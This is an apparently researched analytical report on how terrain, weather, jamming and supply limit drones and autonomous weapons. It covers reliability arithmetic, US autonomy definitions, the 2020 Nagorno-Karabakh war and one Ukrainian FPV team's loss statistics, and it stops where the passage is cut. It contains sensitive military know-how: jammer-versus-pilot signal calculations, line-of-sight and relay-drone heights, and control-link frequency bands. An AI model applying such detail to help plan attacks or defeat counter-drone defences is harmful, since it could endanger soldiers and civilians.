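# How terrain, weather, jamming and supply limit autonomous weapons in combat

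## How drones and ground robots reach a target, and what can stop them

Armies use drones and ground robots, which are vehicles without a crew, to watch the enemy, move supplies and attack. Both sides in Ukraine rely heavily on the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small and usually single-use attack aircraft whose pilot steers by the picture from its forward camera. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can circle an area before diving into a target. An interceptor drone destroys another drone by flying into it or exploding beside it. A ground robot moves on wheels or tracks and may carry ammunition, a wounded soldier, mines or a gun.

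A person usually controls drones and ground robots over a radio link. Armies are now handing parts of the job to software, including, in a few reported cases, the choice of what to attack. How much they can sensibly hand over depends on how often the machines fail and in what way. Many failures have mundane causes, such as a cold battery, a hill between the pilot and the drone, a bad connector, or a road too dangerous for the truck carrying spare parts.

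### One attack from launch to detonation

An FPV drone carrying a small explosive charge to a vehicle ten kilometres away needs its battery to power four motors for the whole flight. Cold slows the chemical reactions in a lithium battery, so its voltage drops under load and the drone may come down well short of its summer range. In damp air near freezing, ice can form on the propellers, which then produce less lift and need more power. Faulty parts end other flights. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on the author's six months as a volunteer on an attack team in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. According to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, his complaints included frequent part failures, jamming and radio signals that a single big tree could block.

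Many drones navigate by satellite signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, block or deceive an enemy's links and navigation, exploits that faintness through jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns the signal in noise, so the receiver stops giving a position and the autopilot can switch to another method. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of trouble and the drone may fly to the wrong place. One fallback is image-based navigation, in which software compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. It doesn't work in fog, and fresh snow can make the ground look nothing like the stored pictures. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) notes that jamming and spoofing often cover an area rather than a single machine, so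 one transmitter can affect every drone that enters it.

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands and one to send back video. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, an account of Ukraine's improvised drones, found that Russian jamming had not broken the control links of the country's small drones, but that video remained an acute vulnerability for both armies. This difference makes physical sense, because a steering command is only a few numbers, which can be sent repeatedly and on changing frequencies, while live video needs a wide channel and comes from a small transmitter on the drone. The report also found that Russian units did better with broad noise than with systematic spoofing.

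Distance also puts the pilot at a disadvantage, because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone 400 times stronger than the commands. Frequency hopping and directional antennas offset some of the jammer's advantage, but the link becomes harder to maintain as the drone approaches a defended target.

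Hills also disrupt the radio link between pilot and drone, even with no enemy involved, because the frequencies that small drones use travel in nearly straight lines. Suppose the pilot's antenna stands 10 metres up and a 20-metre ridge lies halfway along the route, over otherwise flat ground. A straight line from the antenna over the ridge passes 30 metres above the target, and below that height the drone is in the ridge's radio shadow. Some signal bends over the top, so the pilot's picture may break up rather than vanish, but this happens in the last seconds of the dive.

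A person or program then has to recognise the target. Fog scatters light, which makes this harder. Thermal cameras help in darkness and thin haze, but they also lose range in dense fog. Even in clear weather, a cheap camera shows little detail. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in 25 seconds, which leaves less than 25 seconds to recognise the target, aim and, if necessary, call off the attack.

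Software that recognises targets also depends on the pictures it was trained on. A South Korean manufacturer advertises an anti-tank missile trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film, and doubt that this is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than neighbouring frames of a film do. But the frame count doesn't show how many pictures included fog, snow or a half-hidden vehicle.

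On the final approach, the target may move, a branch or net may catch the drone, or its guidance may fail. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet loitering munition locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Even if a drone reaches its target, the warhead still has to detonate, and at an angle that damages the target.

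Drones can't fly missions unless batteries and warheads reach their crews. In late July 2025, Ukrainian servicemen said Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk, the Institute for the Study of War reported, and troops had to carry supplies in on foot. High prices can also limit supply. A 50-kilometre spool of the optical fibre that some drones trail behind them instead of using radio rose from around $300 to around $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent.

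A ground robot goes through much the same sequence, but faces mud, ditches and rubble instead of wind and ice. Its antenna is perhaps a metre off the ground, so it can lose its link behind a fold in the land that a drone would clear easily.

### How small failures multiply

The mission succeeds only if every step does. Its chance of success is therefore the chance that the first step works, times the chance that the second works given that the first did, and so on down the line:

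P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

A demonstration of one component, however good, reveals little about how reliably a drone works, because every step must work for the flight to succeed. If a flight has five steps, and each works 90 per cent of the time once the drone has got that far, about 59 per cent of flights succeed (0.9 to the fifth power). With seven such steps, 48 per cent succeed. Making one of the five steps perfect raises the success rate only to 66 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, each of the five must work about 98 per cent of the time.

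Each step's success rate must be measured given that the earlier steps worked, because failures tend to happen together. The same winter morning weakens the battery, ices the propellers and obscures the camera's view. In the extreme case, all five steps work on nine days out of ten and all five fail on the tenth. Each step then has a 90 per cent success rate, and so does the mission, rather than the 59 per cent expected if the steps failed independently. That yearly average would look excellent to a buyer, but an enemy who can wait for fog could move on the day when every step fails, and sending ten more drones into that fog would not help.

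### What software can take over, and which part makes a weapon autonomous

Software can take over four separate functions. It can fly the drone, holding it level and at a set height. It can navigate to a place without a person steering. It can steer the last stretch of an attack onto a target that a person has already chosen, which engineers call terminal guidance. It can also select the target, choosing which particular vehicle, building or person to attack.

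Under US policy, only target selection makes a weapon autonomous. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may track potential targets, rank them, time the shot and home in, provided that an operator selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than tanks in general.

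The categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies as autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A far more sophisticated drone does not qualify if it crosses a country by image-based navigation but hits the one bridge its operator picked. Lundgren and Wood observe that the wording of the directive's definition also covers landmines, although the directive exempts mines, and they find it too broad for most debates. They still treat it as the standard view, close to that of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and build their own definition on it. A UN expert group agreed on a similar definition in 2026, limited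 to lethal systems.

The US wording is hard to apply in two borderline cases. In the first, which Just Security poses, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. In the second, a weapon could select targets, but its users make that decision themselves. Anduril, a US manufacturer, markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under supervision, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its capacity to do so. That fairly describes how armies behave, but the US approval rules are stricter, because they require a weapon with both an autonomous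 and a semi-autonomous mode to go through review as an autonomous one.

The directive's wording may change, since the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets should count as a weapon, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. In November, Lundgren and Wood were still working from the 2023 text.

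### Hitting the target and sparing everything else

Calling a weapon "reliable" can mean that it has a high mission success rate or a low wrong-target rate. The mission success rate is the share of sorties (single flights by single drones) in which the weapon hits its intended target and works. The wrong-target rate is the share of attacks that strike something or someone the weapon should not have attacked.

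Suppose one army flies 100 remotely piloted drones. Forty hit the vehicles their pilots chose, and sixty lose power or signal and drop into empty fields. The mission success rate is only 40 per cent, but none of the drones hits a wrong target. A second army launches 100 drones that select vehicles by themselves. Ninety destroy enemy armour and ten destroy civilian lorries, so the success rate is 90 per cent and the wrong-target rate is 10 per cent.

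The wrong-target rate also depends heavily on what else is in view. For example, recognition software that picks out 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks would make no wrong selections over an armoured column with no civilians near it. Over a district with five tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, the same software would flag about five of each, so about half of its selections would be wrong.

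Makers can set the software to act only on very clear matches, which spares more lorries but also more camouflaged tanks. A weapon that never attacked would never hit a wrong target, but the Department of Defense explicitly rules out minimising failure that way. Its definition requires reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. Unintended engagements are similar but not identical to wrong-target strikes: they are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If a pilot mistakes a tractor for a tank and the drone hits it, the weapon has arguably done what its operator intended, but the strike still belongs in the wrong-target rate.

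### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its pilot until impact, and that link is often at its worst near the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine pursued machine vision because drones were losing their pilots' signals before they arrived. Machine vision software on board lets a drone lock on to the image of a target and follow it without a link. Ukrainian firms now sell this function as an add-on. Wood and colleagues cite a module from TAF Drones that is meant to keep the drone on target after communication fails, and they describe such systems as a fail-safe for when direct control breaks down.

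How much an army has to delegate to software depends on where the enemy places its jammers. If they protect only the target, the pilot can still select it from outside their range and leave the last few hundred metres to software. One Ukrainian chief executive complained in 2024 that Russian forces were instead placing jammers along the front line, so that drones lost contact soon after launch. Terminal guidance is little use in that case, because the drone never gets close enough for its pilot to pick out a target. Image-based navigation might carry the drone to the right area, but without video nobody can choose a target there. The army can send the drone to a fixed point that someone selected beforehand, which works against a bridge but badly against a moving lorry. Otherwise it must give up the attack, find a link that the jammers cannot disrupt, or let the software choose the target.

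Jamming gives armies a strong incentive to delegate control of drones to software, but it does not force them to. In 2024 and early 2025, when machine vision was proving hard to get right, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, whose cable keeps the pilot in control to the end. Delegating control also doesn't remove most of the other obstacles to reaching a target, such as cold batteries and fog. Software recognises targets no more accurately when the link is lost, and Wood and colleagues' main concerns about this kind of autonomy are reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes.

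The first version of the US Department of Defense directive, from 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost its link would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Under the 2023 definitions, a drone built to pick its own target once the signal drops is an autonomous weapon, even if a pilot steers it whenever the radio works.

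## Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020: armed drones in mountains and cloud

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked along the whole front of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside its recognised borders that Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s. After 44 days Armenia accepted a truce brokered by Russia and gave up large parts of the territory. Azerbaijani drones had destroyed hundreds of guns and vehicles, but fog kept the main armed type out of most of the battle that ended the war. The Azerbaijani government released so much video of the drone strikes that many viewers thought the war had been fought entirely with drones.

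### What Azerbaijan flew, and how it found its targets

The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish propeller-driven drone. Its crew watches through a high-definition camera from a ground station and releases small guided bombs and missiles. Azerbaijan acquired it in 2020, perhaps as late as June, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*. The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) credits Azerbaijan with 50 Harops and 180 loitering munitions of two other Israeli types. Azerbaijan also had about 60 An-2s, old Soviet biplanes that it had converted to remote control to draw Armenian fire.

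When an An-2 flew towards the front, an Armenian crew switched on its radar to track the aircraft. The radar's transmissions revealed its position, and loitering munitions or radar-homing missiles attacked it. TB2s searched for whatever was left and either bombed it or passed its coordinates to the artillery. Special forces behind the lines marked other targets with lasers.

Most Armenian missile systems could do little against the TB2 drone. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) explains that the TB2's missiles outranged the short-range Strela-10 and Osa. The longer-range Krug, Kub and S-300 had radars that ignored small, slow objects to avoid false alarms from birds, so they ignored drones too. Only the Tor, a newer Russian system, was a real threat, and Armenia apparently had six. Azerbaijani operators watched one Tor from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna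 and drove into a garage, then sent several loitering munitions in after it.

### Counting what the drones destroyed

Janovsky, Mitzer and colleagues (2020) kept a public list of losses on the website Oryx and entered a vehicle only if a photograph or video showed it. On 2 November it listed 177 Armenian tanks and 26 Azerbaijani ones, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020), which advised considerable caution. The totals are minimums because the list leaves out undocumented losses. It also undercounts Azerbaijani losses more than Armenian ones, because drones film what they hit and anti-tank crews usually don't.

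Hecht used a later version of the list and counted 563 pieces of Armenian equipment that drones had certainly destroyed, three-quarters of everything in the photographic record. That comes to 13 a day. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed higher Armenian losses, and if drones caused the same share of those, they destroyed 22 pieces a day. Artillery made up 38 per cent of the recorded drone kills, trucks 28 per cent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles only 22 per cent. Most of the strikes therefore hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front line.

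Official claims are much less reliable. The Azerbaijani defence ministry's running total of destroyed air defence systems reached 61 on 7 October and dropped to 27 two days later. Calcara and colleagues put the figure at around sixty for the opening phase, close to the total the ministry had abandoned. ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* points out that one Azerbaijani news report had more Armenian tanks destroyed than Armenia had in service. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones, but the Oryx list supports about 26, most of them loitering munitions. Caucasus Watch's *Political Crisis in Armenia* reported that Colonel-General Movses Hakobyan, who had just retired as Armenia's chief military inspector, told reporters after the war that a wartime lie should not exceed 30 per cent of the truth and that Armenia's had exceeded 100.

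Even a perfect list of wrecks would not be enough to calculate a mission success rate. Azerbaijan released footage only of hits, and neither government has published a reliable count of drone sorties, so the 563 kills could have taken 600 attacks or 2,000. The rate of strikes on wrong targets is even harder to estimate, because the ministry chose the footage and had good reason to leave such strikes out.

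### Mountains hindered the radars more than the drones

Before the war, and for some time after it began, many analysts expected the terrain to save the Armenians from defeat. Kofman and Nersisyan (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War, Two Weeks In*, wrote that the mountains strongly favoured a dug-in defender but left that defender open to attack from above. Azerbaijan had by then taken perhaps 2.8 per cent of the territory, and they saw little sign of a breakthrough in the coming weeks. Two months later Kofman (2020), in *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, conceded that the expectation about terrain had been largely wrong. Terrain did limit where the army could go, and Azerbaijan advanced in the south, where the ground was easiest to cross, and not in the north. The Atlas Institute (2026) notes that the southern Aras valley was also flatter and gave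 the defenders little cover from drones.

Mountains helped the attacker partly because ridges block radar, just as they block a pilot's radio link. A ridge two kilometres from a radar and 500 metres above it hides anything eight kilometres out that flies less than 2,000 metres above the radar. The ridge also blocks the drone's camera, so a drone behind it can't aim unless someone else has found the target. But the drone can come close unseen, and the radar crew loses most of its warning time. Ridges also send back echoes that clutter the radar picture. A defender can fill the gaps with more radars whose fields of view overlap, but six Tors could not do this across a whole mountain region. Kofman and Nersisyan add that the Armenians had put their air defences in exposed, fixed positions.

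A ridge can hide a launcher from an observer on the next hill, but not from a TB2 several kilometres up. Hecht doubts that better camouflage would have saved the Armenians. Most of the theatre had no tall vegetation, and some strike videos show equipment that the drones found in small woods or under nets. Units that stayed hidden also couldn't move up reinforcements, and the mountains forced those that did move onto a few roads. After Azerbaijan took Gamish Mountain, which overlooks a road between the Armenian front and rear, its drones could easily hit traffic on that road.

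Flying high also helped the drones keep their radio links. The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, a NATO body, says the topography made communications difficult, but a high-flying aircraft has a line of sight over ridges that would block the signal to a low one. Distances were also short, with no part of the enclave more than 70 kilometres from Azerbaijani territory. Neither Hecht nor CSIS reports a drone lost to a blocked link.

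Spare parts might have become a problem in a longer war. In October, Armenian forces showed the wreck of a TB2 with a Canadian-made camera, and Canada had reportedly suspended exports, according to the USC Institute of Armenian Studies' *War Update, October 20, 2020* (2020). Such a ban has an effect only as the stock of cameras runs down, and the fighting ended three weeks later.

### Fog over Shusha

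Shusha stands on a plateau above the road that linked Armenia with the regional capital, with cliffs to its south and east. According to a case study from the Modern War Institute at West Point, based partly on interviews with Azerbaijani soldiers, four companies of Azerbaijani special forces walked nearly ten kilometres through wooded mountains. Each company had about 110 men, carrying about 40 kilograms each. They attacked the city on 6 November, mainly from the west, while two brigades tied down Armenian units outside it. Four teams of fifteen had already entered from other directions, two of them by climbing the cliffs with ropes.

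Severe fog arrived on 3 November, thickened on the 5th and 6th, and gave way to low cloud and rain on the 7th. In parts of the city, soldiers could see no more than a few dozen metres. TB2s and attack aircraft could not take part in most of the operation, though small tactical drones gave some support. The fog also helped hide the attackers' approach.

When bad weather grounded their drones, the Azerbaijani troops attacking Shusha were most vulnerable to armour. They had carried all their equipment on their backs, so they had brought few anti-tank missiles and were counting on drones to deal with tanks. They fired the last of the missiles on 6 November. On the rainy morning of the 7th, they had little more than small arms, machine guns and a few light mortars against Armenian infantry and the occasional tank or fighting vehicle. They could call on artillery but were reluctant to shell a city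 that Azerbaijan prized. More missiles arrived around noon, and that evening the troops beat off a counterattack by up to a thousand Armenian soldiers with artillery support. The Modern War Institute concludes that commanders should never plan on drones being available in all weather. It also thinks the attackers were fortunate, because the defenders had hardly fortified the city and three nearby Armenian battalions had refused orders to advance.

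How long the drones were absent is less certain than this account suggests. Spencer's *The 2020 Battle of Shusha*, published in 2025, mentions dense fog only on 7 November and says drones scouted for the troops in the first hours of fighting in the city. It also says, based on Azerbaijani reports, that some 400 men climbed the cliffs. Spencer co-wrote the Modern War Institute study too, so the two conflicting accounts share an author. Calcara and colleagues support the longer absence, saying that fog lay over the city by the time the assault began, but they rely on *The Battle of Shusha City and the Missed Lessons*, an earlier Modern War Institute article that Spencer co-wrote. Much of the published evidence about the fog thus comes from one researcher and from the winning side. All the versions agree that drones missed a full day of the fighting. The interview-based study is the better guide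 because it gives the weather for each day, so the drones probably missed the assault as well.

The effect of weather during the rest of the war can only be guessed. The Armenians reported at least four days without drone strikes, and Azerbaijan released no new strike videos on 14 days, but Hecht could not tell whether it had none to release or chose to withhold them. The truce of 10 November came before winter, so Azerbaijan never had to run the campaign through months of snow and low cloud.

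### The evidence for jamming

Two reports credit Russian-made electronic warfare with stopping Azerbaijani drones. One concerns the Polye-21, which Russia had supplied to Armenia. CSIS writes that it disrupted drone operations "but only for four days". Calcara and colleagues, citing CSIS, call it very effective, which is much more than their source supports. Hecht traces a very similar claim to an Armenian general, apparently Hakobyan, who said after the war that the system had been used successfully for several days. He did not explain whether it brought drones down or only forced their crews to fly them by hand, as the loss of satellite navigation might. He was also criticising the government's conduct of the war at the time. Sanamyan's (2020) summary of the general's press conference, in *War Update For November 19, 2020*, covers his complaints about air defence but doesn't mention jamming.

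The other report, published by Asia Times in October 2020, described a Krasukha jammer at the Russian base in Gyumri, Armenia, that had supposedly knocked out at least nine TB2s. The article qualified the claim with "if true", and Gyumri is a long way from the front. The Oryx list, as reproduced by Calcara and colleagues, has two TB2s lost in the entire war, along with eight drones of unknown type. The claim is consistent with that list only if at least seven of the eight unidentified drones were TB2s. The Polye-21 may well have caused trouble for a few days, since jamming a satellite signal is not hard, but no public evidence shows how much.

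The evidence for Azerbaijani jamming is also weak. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, suggested that electronic warfare had blinded Armenian radars and might have been the key to the whole campaign, but said this was not entirely clear. Calcara and colleagues state the same thing as fact, relying on a Turkish defence magazine.

### Whether drones decided the war

Rubin argues that drones destroyed a formidable air defence and then wore down the army beneath it until Armenia had to accept humiliating terms. Calcara and colleagues reply that the air defence was not formidable. Azerbaijan flew some of the same models that other forces had shot down in Libya and Syria. Sixteen TB2s crashed or were shot down in Libya in the first half of 2020, compared with two on the Karabakh list. The comparison is suggestive, but without sortie counts for either war we can't calculate loss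 rates.

There is plenty of other evidence that the defence was poor. Armenian units could not share radar data properly, so a battery sometimes detected a drone it could not hit and had no way to pass the target to a battery that could. IRSEM's *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*, a French study, rates Armenian command and communications below requirements. Troops moved in large groups, in the open, by day. Azerbaijan had used loitering munitions against them in 2016, yet Kofman records that Armenia later bought second-hand Osa systems from Jordan, and according to Hakobyan it also bought Su-30 fighters that had no weapons. Armenia also had less to spend, with a 2020 defence budget of $638 million against Azerbaijan's $2.2 billion.

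Sources disagree on how quickly the Karabakh forces lost their air defences. According to a Russian study that the NATO Defense College reviewed, air and artillery strikes destroyed 60 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of the forces' artillery, at the very start of the war. Kofman and Nersisyan counted 13 short-range systems destroyed in the first three days. They saw no systematic campaign against air defences and thought Azerbaijan had improvised its turn to drones after its first ground attacks stalled. If they are right, Azerbaijan did not open the war with the well-planned drone offensive described in later accounts.

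The drones did so well because the air defence was weak, but they still mattered. Hecht is firm that Azerbaijan would not have won as it did without them, and just as firm that they did not win the war alone. Azerbaijan admitted to 2,783 soldiers killed, slightly more than the 2,718 that Armenia had then confirmed, according to the Associated Press' *Azerbaijan says 2,783 troops killed over Nagorno-Karabakh*. It would not have lost so many if its soldiers had only had to occupy ground that drones had already cleared. Hecht also thinks a well-handled crewed air force would have done at least as well, but Azerbaijan did not have one and could not easily afford it.

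*The drone revolution?*, a later academic response, criticises the debate for sorting everyone into enthusiasts and sceptics, with little room for views in between. Hecht and Kofman both take a middle position, which fits the evidence best. Drones spent weeks wearing down the guns and supply lines of an opponent that could barely counter them. The front then gave way, and infantry took the ground. A better-defended army might have fared very differently.

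### How much of it was autonomous

By the US definition, the TB2 was not an autonomous weapon, because its crew chose what to bomb. Nor were the An-2s, which were used for deception and did not select targets. John Antal, a retired US Army colonel quoted by the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, nevertheless called the conflict "the first war decided by autonomous weapons".

It is unclear whether the Harop was used as an autonomous weapon. By most descriptions, an operator can choose its target through its camera, or it can home on a radar's transmissions by itself, as the older Harpy does. If a radar began transmitting in response to an An-2 and a Harop then dived on it without an operator choosing that radar, the Harop would count as an autonomous weapon. Hecht and CSIS report what the loitering munitions hit, but not which mode they were in. Many of the videos of their strikes came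 from a TB2 circling overhead, which suggests that people had often found the target first.

If some Harops did select radars without an operator, the task was unusually easy, because an air defence radar emits a strong, distinctive signal that hardly any civilian source resembles. Their success would be very little evidence that software can tell a tank from a tractor by camera. Radar homing also works in fog, but it could not have been used against the tanks at Shusha, which had no radar.

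## One attack-drone team in Donbas, 2024–25: jamming, terrain and faults

The TB2s over Nagorno-Karabakh kept their radio links partly because they flew high above the ridges. An FPV drone has to descend to the height of a trench, a vehicle or a doorway, while its pilot sits up to ten kilometres away behind trees and houses. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, recorded what happened to the drones his team flew in Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Unlike official Ukrainian figures, which mostly count hits, his statistics also cover failures and give a cause for most of them.

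### What happened to each hundred flights

The team's mission success rate was 43 per cent. The other sorties ended as follows.

| Result | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and detonated | 43% |
| Hit the target, warhead failed | about 10% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming, with no warning to the team | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone | at least 3% |
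| Everything else, if the rows above do not overlap | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder if every failed sortie had exactly one cause, and it looks too small. It has to cover batteries that died in flight, links that broke behind hills, misses, and collisions with trees and power lines. Jajcay describes the misses and collisions as routine even for experienced pilots. Some categories probably overlap. A pilot who loses the picture just above a treeline may not know whether the trees or a jammer caused it, so the 31 per cent could include some drones that would have lost their link anyway.

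About 53 of every 100 drones reached the target, but nearly one in five of those failed to explode. Better fuses alone could have raised the success rate by up to ten percentage points. Ending enemy jamming would have raised it further. If the 31 jammed drones had done as well as the other 69, the success rate would have risen to 62 per cent, but more than a third of sorties would still have failed.

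These figures come from one team over six months in one of the most heavily contested sectors of the front. Jajcay does not say how many sorties the team flew, so the margin of error is unknown. With 100 sorties, chance alone could move a true rate of 43 per cent up or down by about ten points, and with 400 by about five. Some of the jamming losses were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating near the target.

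### Missions refused and drones that never took off

The 43 per cent success rate excludes missions that the team turned down because of weather, a technical problem or interference. With those included, Jajcay puts the rate at between 20 and 30 per cent. For every 100 missions flown, the 43 hits would then be 30 per cent of about 143 requests or 20 per cent of 215, which implies that the team refused between about 43 and 115 missions.

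The 43 per cent rate applies only to conditions that the crew thought good enough to try. A commander who needs a particular machine gun destroyed this afternoon should expect a rate closer to the lower figure. Darkness and bad weather each explain part of the gap. Few of the team's drones had night vision, which doubled the price of a drone, and a Ukrainian winter night lasts about 14 hours.

Faults removed more drones before launch. A quarter of those delivered could not take off, most often because of a bad radio receiver or video transmitter, and crews usually discovered this only while preparing to fly. Of 100 delivered drones, then, 75 flew and about 32 hit and detonated:

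1 ÷ (0.75 × 0.43) ≈ 3.1 delivered drones per successful hit

This is slightly pessimistic, because a software update sometimes fixed the fault and crews took spare parts from the drones they could not repair.

A sortie used about $500 of materiel, or roughly $1,160 per successful hit. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so the same money buys at least eleven, though Jajcay doesn't say how many shells a hit takes. Most of his team's sorties aimed to finish off targets that a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone had already struck. At most one sortie in ten was a precision strike of the kind that justifies having FPV drones, so each such strike cost $5,000 or more. He can't recall hitting anything beyond mortar range. In the best conditions, his sorties took about 15 minutes from request to impact, compared with less than five for a good mortar crew.

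He concludes that NATO armies should buy mortars, and a few better loitering munitions for rare precision strikes. That may be right for an army with plenty of mortars and shells, but Ukraine has had less choice. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments call their own use of FPVs extremely inefficient and blame the lack of alternatives.

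### Trees and the last fifteen metres

Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle. The link was unreliable even with every jammer switched off, because things on the ground come between a drone and its pilot as the drone descends.

Suppose the pilot's antenna stands on a 10-metre mast, 8 kilometres from the target over flat ground, and a line of trees 15 metres tall stands 200 metres short of the target. The straight line from the antenna over the treetops climbs only 5 metres in 7.8 kilometres. Above the target, its height is

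15 + 200 × (15 − 10) ÷ 7,800 ≈ 15.1 metres

Below about 15 metres, the trees block the line between the drone and the antenna, and the pilot loses the link. In practice the cutoff is not sharp, because some signal passes through the leaves and because an obstacle close to the signal's path weakens it even without blocking it. A target farther behind the trees is no easier to hit. The antenna is lower than the treetops, so the height at which the drone loses the link increases with distance behind the trees.

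The steeper the dive, the less time the pilot flies blind. At 20 metres a second, a drone diving at 45 degrees covers the last 15 metres of height in about one second. At 10 degrees it needs more than four. Jajcay's pilots therefore climbed and pointed the drone at the target, so that inertia would carry it there after the link broke. This works much better against a parked vehicle than a doorway or basement entrance, which a drone has to enter almost level and close to the ground. In this example, a pilot making that low approach might have no picture for the whole 200 metres behind the trees, or about ten seconds.

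From 8 kilometres away, an antenna would have to be 600 metres up to have a line of sight over those trees to the ground at the target, which is too high for a mast. A relay drone, which receives the signals and sends them on, can be much closer. At 2 kilometres from the target, it needs only 150 metres of height. If it hovers at 300 metres, its line of sight to the target passes 15 metres above the treetops.

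Both armies use a second drone to relay signals to the attacking one. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe Russian crews using a Z-16 reconnaissance drone to find a target and pass signals to a Lancet loitering munition until the Lancet reached the area. Ukrainian surveillance drones do similar work, according to Watling. But the enemy can shoot down or jam the relay drone, and the attack fails without it. Watling advises armies to assume a steady loss of surveillance drones.

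The distance between pilot and target has also tended to grow. Both sides now hunt drone pilots, who have to stay still while flying. This has pushed pilots back from the front and reduced how far beyond it they can strike. Watling's review of Ukrainian military statistics for 2025 found that most FPV kills happened within three kilometres either side of the foremost Ukrainian positions. Jajcay similarly recalls never needing to strike beyond mortar range.

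### How a small jammer beats a distant pilot

A jammer near the target has the opposite advantage, because it is close to the drone just when the pilot is farthest away. Received power falls with the square of distance, so with two transmitters of equal power, a jammer 200 metres from the drone and a pilot 8 kilometres from it, the ratio at the drone's receiver is

(8,000 ÷ 200)² = 40² = 1,600

The noise arrives 1,600 times stronger than the pilot's commands. To match a one-watt jammer at that point, the pilot would need a 1,600-watt transmitter, which would be heavy to carry and very easy for the enemy to locate. Earlier in the flight, if the jammer lies straight ahead, the two signals are equally strong halfway between the pilot and the jammer, but one kilometre from the jammer the noise is already about 50 times stronger.

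The 1,600-fold advantage applies to the pilot's commands, which the drone receives. The drone sends its video to a receiver beside the pilot, about 8 kilometres from both the drone and the jammer, so distance doesn't favour the jammer. A jammer can still block the video if it is more powerful than the drone's small transmitter or closer to the pilot.

A relay 2 kilometres from the drone helps here too, cutting the jammer's advantage over the command link from 1,600-fold to 100-fold, again assuming equal power. With a good antenna, a jam-resistant signal may then get through, though the cheap analogue equipment that Jajcay's team used probably would not be good enough.

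Jammers also have to transmit on the right frequency. In 2023 most FPV control links used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they had spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. If a jammer had to cover all 900 megahertz at once to catch a command signal one megahertz wide, only a nine-hundredth of its power would fall on the signal, and the advantage of 1,600 would shrink to less than two. An army can respond with more jammers, each covering part of the range, but Molloy found that neither the number of jammers nor their coverage along the front had kept up.

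A new frequency can therefore matter as much as a better drone, at least for a while. In one operation near Pokrovsk in 2024, Russia brought in hundreds of operators whose drones used a frequency that Ukrainian forces were not ready to jam. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted, according to a Ukrainian soldier cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans.

Jajcay's 31 per cent is a poor guide to jamming losses in 2026 because his drones sent unencrypted analogue signals, and few had the frequency hopping and digital video that have since become common. Jammers have changed too, so the rate may not have fallen. In October 2025 Watling still judged that electronic warfare could close off part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPVs. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming, and terminal guidance can take over after a radio link breaks.

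### Jammed by one's own side

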